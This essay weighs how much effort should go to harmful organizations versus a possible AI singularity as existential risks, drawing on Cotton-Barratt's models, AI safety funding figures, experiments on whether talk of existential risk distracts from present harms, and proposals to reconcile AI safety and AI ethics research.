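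This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes nearly the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If someone increases the total by 1 percent today, it will still be 1 percent higher at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that 1 percent is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so a late problem no longer loses value by having more time. What counts is how big an increase one unit makes, which depends on how much work people have done so far. They had done about three times as much on late AI, so:

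0.22 × 3 = 0.66

In this model, extra work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and he concluded only weakly that people should do more to prepare for early AI. The estimates don't support a much stronger conclusion, since the first model's answer ranges from 0.12, using the lowest figure for every term, to 153, using the highest.

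He also suspected that people avoid preparing for unlikely dangers because they don't want to look silly. If AI does not arrive early, 20 years spent preparing for it will seem wasted, even if the work was a good bet. His early period runs until 2035, and several current forecasts put human-level AI well before then.

### What has to change for organizations

These numbers all compare one date for AI with another, so none of them applies to harmful organizations. In an appendix, Cotton-Barratt extends the formula to any two existential risks by adding a term for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty. This term seldom matters much. For example, if one problem's difficulty could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude and the other's within three, the term changes the answer by a factor of two.

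Comparing harmful organizations with a singularity also requires a term for severity. Cotton-Barratt's formula counts every existential catastrophe as equally bad, which is reasonable for comparing two similar AI catastrophes but not for comparing a permanent dictatorship with extinction.

The formula also assumes that people face a problem once and either solve it in time or don't. That assumption fits a singularity better than it fits war or tyranny. A treaty that prevented nuclear war for ten years would remove only ten years of danger, and governments would then have to renew it. So anyone using the formula has to choose a period, estimate the chance that organizations cause a catastrophe within it, and count protection only for as long as it lasts.

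Cotton-Barratt recommends assuming logarithmic returns when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, and modeling the difficulty directly when they know more. People have centuries of experience restraining governments and companies, so they may know more about how hard that is than about how hard it is to align a superintelligence. But a harmful organization can adapt to efforts to stop it, and a misaligned AI might do the same, so neither problem has a fixed difficulty.

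### Dividing effort between the two

Suppose that, after allowing for probability, severity and difficulty, organizations deserve three times as much weight as a singularity. The world already devotes 90 units of effort to organizations and 10 to the singularity. If returns are logarithmic, the total benefit is:

3 × ln(effort on organizations) + ln(effort on the singularity)

An extra unit of effort is worth about 3/90, or 0.033, on organizations and about 1/10, or 0.1, on the singularity. The extra unit therefore does three times as much good on the singularity, even though that risk has only a third of the weight. This advantage shrinks as effort on the singularity grows and disappears at 30 units, because 1/30 equals 3/90, so all of the next 20 units should go to the singularity.

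| Use of the next 20 units | Effort on organizations | Effort on the singularity | Added benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to organizations | 110 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 15 to organizations, 5 to the singularity | 105 | 15 | 0.87 |
| All to the singularity | 90 | 30 | 1.10 |

For someone who thinks organizations deserve three times the weight, three to one is the right ratio for total spending, including what others have already spent. In the middle row, the first 20 new units are needed to reach that ratio, and after that three of every four should go to organizations. A common mistake is to think organizations should get three-quarters of any new money from the start.

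If organizations deserved more than nine times the singularity's weight, the next unit should go to them despite the 90 units they already have. The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the benefit rose with the square root of effort instead of its logarithm, an extra unit would at first be equally valuable on either danger, and the best use of the next 20 would be 18 for organizations and 2 for the singularity. Cotton-Barratt warned that the results of his own models depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and the results here depend on it just as much.

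### Whether AI risk is still neglected

A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* agreed that unfriendly organizations were a major threat and had killed tens of millions of people, but argued that a small group could have more influence on the risk from unfriendly AI. Many people and institutions were already studying and fighting unfriendly organizations, the commenter wrote, and had been winning for the last few hundred years, while even the people trying to build artificial general intelligence ignored the danger of unfriendly AI.

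Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had made a similar argument that April in a forum discussion called *against "AI risk"*. He wrote that people already put enormous effort into fighting over politics and values, so a few more voices would add little. Another commenter wrote that the Singularity Institute had a budget of about $500,000 in 2010, when Americans gave about $291 billion to charity. The budget was roughly one dollar for every $580,000 donated.

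AI safety has far more money now. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its totals for the last three years. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The last row of the table adds these up, but it counts some grants twice because they appear under two funders.

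| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| All funders on Manifund's list, AI safety | – | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion expected |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. The number of people working on AI safety has also grown, though more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. The field is still small, about an eighth the size of the US Peace Corps in 2010, but the danger is no longer ignored.

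Some of this money is tied to the companies that build AI. Manifund expects $250 million of the 2026 total to come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. As of November 1, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalizing in June. Coefficient Giving, which also invests in AI companies, says it donates those shares to a malaria charity by default so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. People who worry about harmful organizations may well think that a foundation with billions of dollars in one AI company is unlikely to pay for work that would restrain that company.

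It's much harder to add up what the world spends against harmful organizations. A broad count that included courts, police, newspapers, human rights groups, arms control agencies and armies would far exceed $1.85 billion, but Cotton-Barratt's formula includes only relevant work. Prosecuting shoplifters does nothing to prevent a permanent dictatorship, and military spending can make the danger worse. The 2012 reply is probably right that far more relevant effort goes into restraining harmful organizations in general, but how much more depends on which work is counted as relevant.

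80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that the danger of a few people using AI to gain enormous power is important and neglected enough to deserve much more effort, and ranks it among the world's most pressing issues. A LessWrong post with the same main title agrees that far too few people work on it. The post's writer belongs to a group that does this work and so has an interest in saying so, but the post names only two other such groups.

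As an invented example, suppose that people spend $20 million a year on preventing AI-enabled dictatorship and $1.85 billion on AI safety as a whole, and that the first problem deserves a tenth of the weight of the second. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would still do about nine times as much good against dictatorship as it would in AI safety as a whole, because 0.1/20 is about nine times 1/1,850. The 2012 reply contrasted harmful organizations, which many people fought, with AI, which almost everyone ignored. Today the most neglected work may be on harmful organizations that use AI.

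Even when a problem is neglected, extra effort may not help. 80,000 Hours thinks that most people, except those well placed to help, should keep power concentration in mind without working on it directly for now, because the subject is new and a badly executed plan could backfire. In 2012, one commenter thought AI risk was probably the best cause to support but wasn't sure that the Singularity Institute could use more than $500,000 a year.

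Money and people also aren't always equally scarce. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are set to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the number of people working in the field grew less than threefold over three years. Coefficient Giving is now asking people to start new AI safety organizations and offering some of them more than $20 million, which suggests that it has more money than projects to spend it on. If so, a capable researcher might do more good in AI safety than a donor could, and the donor might do more good elsewhere.

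### Why Bill Gates reportedly preferred biology

Shulman also reported, in *against “AI risk”*, that Bill Gates thought AI was more likely than biology to cause an existential catastrophe but preferred to work on biological risks. Gates supposedly gave two reasons: biology was more likely to cause a catastrophe that humanity would survive, at least in the medium term, and people could do more about it. This is a secondhand account from 2012 and may not describe what Gates thinks now.

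The reasons are sensible whether or not Gates held them. The first depends partly on values, since someone who cares only about extinction would give much less weight to a pandemic that killed a hundred million people. The second is about how much extra work would help, so people could accept it whatever their values. Shulman accepted part of it, noting that small outbreaks let people learn and prompt governments to prepare for larger ones, whereas the first AI catastrophe might be the last.

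But he drew the opposite conclusion about where to work. Most people care about ordinary catastrophes at least as much as about extinction, so they will readily pay to prevent pandemics. Someone who cares especially about extinction should expect biological risk to get more money than they would give it, and can do more good by working on something other people overlook. The same argument applies to wars and dictatorships, which frighten people whether or not they could end humanity. The argument was stronger in 2012 than it is now. At least one funder, Coefficient Giving, gave AI safety more than five times as much as biosecurity in 2025, although governments and health agencies also work on pandemics.

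### Practicing on existing organizations

Another argument for working on organizations first is that people might learn from them how to make AI safe. In the thread under sbenthall's post, a commenter who appears to be Ilya Shpitser, a researcher on causal inference, proposed starting with organizations such as North Korea, Microsoft and the United Nations as an easier version of the AI problem. They all pursue goals with more than human ability, but none is in danger of suddenly becoming vastly more intelligent, so people have time to study them and can test theories on real cases. Their goals and methods are also simple enough for people to understand. If we can't make these organizations friendly, the commenter argued, we have no hope of doing it with an AI that rapidly improves itself.

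Shpitser also expected the work to be useful immediately, since a method for making governments or companies serve people better would be valuable even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. He suggested that AI safety researchers look for problems they shared with political science and economics.

Muehlhauser first replied that he didn't know what making an organization friendly would mean, since working out what friendliness requires probably takes a superintelligence. When Shpitser asked whether this meant that nobody could make progress beforehand, Muehlhauser said that people could work on the theory of friendly AI without a superintelligence, but couldn't make a corporation friendly to test it.

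Other commenters argued that organizations might be the harder case because a computer follows its program, whereas employees lie, embezzle, forget instructions and make excuses. A designer can specify an AI's goals in code, but can only write a company's goals into a mission statement and hope that people follow it. Someone replied that machines reflect the values of the people who program them, so an organization's faults can reappear in its AI.

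If these commenters are right, Shpitser's "no hope" conclusion doesn't follow, because failing to reform North Korea would mainly show that its rulers don't want reform. But the objection about computers has become weaker. Developers now train AI systems instead of writing out their goals line by line, and they often can't tell what the training has produced. They have to judge a model largely by what it does, much as shareholders judge a manager. Shpitser thought the disagreement came from different guesses about what advanced AI would look like. He thought it could quite possibly be a community of competing and cooperating agents. Lessons about arranging unreliable or selfish people into a trustworthy institution would then apply more directly.

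The claim that organizations give people plenty of time has held up less well. Reforming a large institution can take decades, which is too long for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. On short timelines, applying what political scientists and economists already know about monitoring people would make more sense than starting new experiments.

### Hedging across timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns governments against two ways of misusing uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. One is to plan around whichever plausible date they like best. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree. They may not agree until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude emergency measures will be left.

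Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. People who already work on AI safety may overdo it, to the point of betting on an early date.

Slower projects can still be worthwhile by Ord's estimates. A book takes about five years to have much effect, from the first plan to a year or more after publication. He sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Because his median date for transformative AI is 2038, even a project that took 12 years would keep about half. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time. Besides the chance of finishing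 too late, another reason to switch is that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. Ord thinks this second reason matters more in some cases.

He also warns that by 2035 the leading AI companies, the governments in power and the technology may all be different. Work tailored to today's companies and politicians would then be less useful, whichever danger it is meant to prevent.

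One reader agreed that people should spread their probability for AI's arrival over many dates but thought most people should still focus on early AI. The reader argued that the world would be more dangerous if AI came early, and that plans for this case would be easier to make because less would have changed. Work aimed at early AI would also usually be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late AI would be if it came early. Another reader noticed that researchers who study AI problems other than alignment hardly ever explain how anyone would solve them if AI arrived soon. That criticism applies to much of the work on preventing dictatorship, since new laws and institutions usually take years.

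Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares work that reduces the risk of AI takeover with work that makes the future better if no takeover happens, such as preventing AI-enabled coups. The value of each depends on how well the other succeeds, as in the formula that *Beyond Existential Risk* applied to world government.

Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding AI takeover, and a future without one would be worth 50 on an invented scale. Cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 50, or 0.5, to the expected value. Making the future without takeover one point better adds 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. If people later raised the chance of avoiding takeover to 90 percent, the same improvement would add 0.9.

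Forethought compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without judging how likely each is. It estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition carries a greater risk of extreme power concentration. The 2035 scenario's future would also be 55 to 90 percent more valuable than that of the 2045 scenario, by which time authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. A researcher would therefore have to cut takeover risk by up to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as cutting it by one point in the 2035 scenario.

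Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers should probably concentrate on the short timeline, because they may well be able to make a difference in that time. Donors should probably focus on the middle timeline, because new projects take time to absorb large sums. The Effective Altruism movement has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and at that rate its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years.

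For improving the future in other ways, including preventing coups, Forethought favors focusing on timelines longer than ten years, because humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if it has longer to prepare. This conclusion is less certain. Forethought describes its note as rough and doesn't settle whether people could improve the future more on long timelines or short ones, and extreme power concentration is most likely on short ones. If a few safeguards adopted in the next year or two could prevent a coup, that work would be more urgent than Forethought's general conclusion suggests. But if effective safeguards need new laws and experienced institutions, they may not be ready by the end of 2027, and most of their value would come from cases where AI takes longer.

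## Whether attention to one danger takes it from the other

People who put harmful organizations first often add that talk of a singularity does harm by distracting the public and politicians from what companies and governments are doing now. If so, a speech about superintelligence can do harm even when nobody spends money because of it, and anyone dividing effort between the two dangers should allow for that harm.

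### The distraction argument

An editorial in the journal Nature made this case in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to it, quotes its conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, likewise complained that such narratives draw policy attention and funding away from present harms. Critics usually make the argument in a few sentences, so Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out its premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*:

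1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves. AI companies use it to steer discussion toward future risks. And it leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms AI causes today.
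3. So it distracts people from those harms.

The "real harms" here are mostly problems such as biased algorithms, misinformation and loss of privacy. Companies and governments cause many of them, but few of these harms could kill everyone or make a tyranny permanent. Swoboda and colleagues also use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone, which leaves out permanent dictatorship. Evidence on whether concern about extinction reduces attention to bias is therefore only indirect evidence on whether concern about a singularity reduces attention to the worst things organizations could do.

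Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the investment in generative AI, which grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives were too, even though they played down their products' dangers. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were historically inaccurate, so at least one large company was paying attention to a present problem. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models.

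These are examples, and a critic could collect others. One is out of date, since California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models in 2025. The paper also doesn't come from a neutral party, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI. But critics who say that talk of existential risk causes these effects need evidence too, and Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any.

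### Whether attention is fixed

The second premise is strongest if attention is fixed, so that any gain for one danger is a loss for the other. A person's working week and a newspaper's front page are fixed, but the total attention people give to AI grew a great deal after ChatGPT appeared.

Suppose people spend 90 hours on present harms and 10 on the singularity, and a few years later they spend 140 and 60. Present harms have gained 50 hours even though their share has dropped from 90 to 70 percent. If the people behind the 50 extra hours on the singularity would otherwise have ignored AI, present harms lost nothing, but if they would have worked on present harms, those would have received 190 hours instead of 140. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google searches for AI ethics and funding for ethics organizations held steady or grew while concern about existential risk rose. These trends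 rule out a collapse in attention to present harms, but they don't show whether it would have grown more without the concern about existential risk.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to list the negative effects of AI mentioned in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks made up about 3.5 percent of the 47,731 effects listed. If journalists had replaced every one of them with a present harm, coverage of present harms would have grown by less than 4 percent. But the count gives a front-page story and a passing remark equal weight, and paywalls and dead links kept most of the articles out of the sample, so existential risk may have been more prominent than its share suggests.

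### What headlines did to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

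Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

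| Rating | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
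| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Seven of these ten results are for immediate harms, and in six of them concern rose slightly or hardly changed. In the seventh, from the second study, concern fell by 0.42 points, as would be expected if the distraction argument were right. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study found no such drop, but it had no British participants, so there could still be a real drop confined to Britain.

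Participants also thought AI was less able and less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms. But participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, so the difference is in how probable they thought each was.

A more basic limitation of the ratings is that someone can give both dangers ten out of ten, whereas a voter or an editor often has to put one first. Coleman and colleagues came closer to testing such a choice with the experiment in which people lowered their threshold for putting extinction first but ranked it no higher. That result is also evidence against displacement, though people were ranking extinction against problems like poverty and healthcare, not harm from AI.

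Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post about the study, noted that the conclusion applies in only one direction. It doesn't show whether worrying about present harms makes people care less about extinction, which someone who ranks the singularity first would want to know.

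### Lawmakers, funders and companies

A legislature could neglect present harms even if no voter did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individuals but says they leave questions about funding and regulation open. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once accepted the distraction argument, also separates individuals from policy and now thinks he was wrong about both. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he says that campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate. This is one observer's judgment, but American state laws are fairly consistent with it.

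In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) tracked 210 bills from 42 states that could affect private AI companies. Only 2.9 percent of their count concerned the most advanced or general models and 5.4 percent "AI safety", compared with 11.7 percent for high-risk automated decisions, 9.6 percent for employment and 8.8 percent for health.

Efforts against one present harm did weaken the next year. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1 but found that broad protection against algorithmic discrimination had nearly collapsed, most visibly in Colorado, which cut back its 2024 law. State lawmakers did not turn to superintelligence instead. Fourteen of the new laws dealt with companion chatbots, and only Illinois was about to add a full law on the most advanced models. Gluck and colleagues had already reported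 strong opposition to broad laws like Colorado's from industry and free-market groups. President Trump had ordered officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws, while sparing laws on child safety and data centers. The opposition and the order both explain the collapse better than a fear of extinction does.

Britain is a stronger example for the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the international summit that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 as a sign of how far existential risk had entered policy. The House of Lords later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But we can't show that the summit displaced anything without knowing what Sunak's officials would otherwise have done with the time. Debates in other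 parliaments don't help much either. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) found that lost jobs and income made up 53 percent of the talk about threats in 33 parliaments, but it looked only at debates about AI and work.

Funders have increased their spending on both dangers. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* announced that ten foundations would spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on areas such as work, education and democracy. The first shared grants were small. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $8 million awarded and $10 million reserved for an open call. The full commitment averages $100 million a year, about 5 percent of what funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026. But this gap doesn't show that funding one cause reduced funding for the other. A donor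 who gave up on AI safety might fund work on pandemics or malaria instead of campaigns against biased algorithms.

*Brainrot* (2026) suggests that companies concentrate on harms that the law covers, that affect their profits or that they can easily identify, which would explain why hate speech gets more attention than addiction to chatbots. The paper leaves testing this to later research. If this is right, a company that ignores a present harm probably does so because it faces no legal or financial penalty, and less talk of superintelligence wouldn't change that.

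Some companies may still gain from the talk. Engine, which speaks for startups, says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that the similar rules for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois may suit the largest developers. Engine has an interest in saying so, and it is concerned about small companies, not people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that describing AI as an independent agent can hide the decisions of the people who built it. That would help a company escape blame.

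But companies can also gain from the opposite message. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention and was skeptical of speculative predictions. That position suited a company developing advanced AI. Companies can also influence policy without either message. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that industry had disproportionate influence on the reports of US state AI committees, which seldom considered slowing AI down or refusing to use it. The fact that someone benefits from a warning is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

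### Proposals for working together

Several writers have argued that the two sides should stop competing. Baum (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, proposed three steps that would help with both present and future AI. Researchers could learn to value benefits to society above technical achievement. They could also study problems that weak and powerful systems share, such as harmful side effects. For example, a military drone might kill civilians as well as its targets, and a superintelligence built to trade shares might attack people. Governments could build closer links with AI experts to write better rules.

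In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and traces part of their quarrel to a shared principle that everyone's life counts equally. People who oppose racial bias hold this principle, and many futurists extend it to people not yet born, which makes present injustices look small by comparison. Baum would rather divide researchers into those who build AI to benefit society and those who build it for its intellectual interest. He advises starting with present harms, because more people care about them, and expects that researchers who learn to care about society will turn their attention to advanced AI when it arrives.

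That plan can work only if the habit spreads faster than the technology, but by 2025 AI safety and AI ethics researchers were still working mostly apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. A few authors provided most of the links between the two fields.

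Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, appeal to each side's own interests. They argue that people worried about the distant future should care about present policies and collaborations, because these affect what is possible later, and that people working on immediate problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen strengthen the case for people worried about the distant future to care about the present by tracing how current AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely.

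Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the trouble, because they mix the timing and duration of effects with how advanced the AI is, how certain the harm is and how extreme it would be. The table applies these four dimensions to some of the dangers in this comparison.

| Danger | AI required | How long effects could last | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
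| Biased hiring software | Present | Years or decades | Well documented | Serious, not existential |
| Surveillance that keeps a regime in power | Present | Perhaps forever | Partly documented | Possibly existential |
| A coup using AI | More advanced | Perhaps forever | Speculative | Possibly existential |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Far more advanced | Forever | Speculative | Existential |

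Someone who wants to work on well-understood problems and someone who wants to prevent the worst outcomes could both choose to work on surveillance. They would be less likely to notice this if they had already sorted themselves into near-term and long-term camps. Clearer labels still won't settle every disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that a person who believes we should help the worst-off first may choose to work on present injustices regardless of the forecasts.

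Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, look for agreement that doesn't require shared reasons. They borrow a concept from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people support the same measure without settling their deeper disagreements. It suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. For AI, they suggest rules on publishing research that others could misuse, on military AI, on disinformation, and on technology that lets authorities monitor and manipulate citizens. One person might support limits on that technology to protect privacy today, and another to stop a regime from making its values permanent.

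Stix and Maas also argue from history that experts have more influence when they are united. Biologists agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and scientists who opposed missile defenses helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. But nanotechnology researchers quarreled publicly in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. Three cases can't show that unity gave the experts their influence, and the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons for signing the treaty.

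### Limited time and conflicting rules

Critics of reconciliation can reply that agreeing to care about everything doesn't create more time or money. States enacted only about 9 percent of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, and most legislatures finish their sessions by July. A legislator who can get one AI bill through has to decide what goes into it, and that choice can matter a lot. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that it covered only the largest models, while smaller specialized ones might do as much damage. The bill would not have covered a program that unfairly rejects job applicants.

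Research priorities can conflict as well. Swoboda and colleagues concede that someone worried about current systems might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this achieves nothing. The commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* who noted that the study's conclusion applies in one direction also feared that people who see one present fault as the real problem would draw money and talent into fixing it, then approve of more powerful AI once it was fixed. The commenter preferred a halt to development, which would also give time to address present harms. But a halt wouldn't remove the biased software that employers and courts already use.

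Some people don't want an alliance between the two camps. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, has said that people who warn of existential risk are not natural allies of those working on present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do to poorer countries, so a truce might still leave those countries out.

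Stix and Maas admit that agreements without shared reasons can be brittle, can be too vague to change anything, and can end a debate that would have produced a better policy. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that measures against everyday harms seldom conflict with measures against extinction, but that different existential dangers often require opposite measures. Two groups might campaign together against government surveillance for years and still split over whether to merge the leading AI projects, because a merger would probably make a human takeover more likely and an AI takeover less likely.
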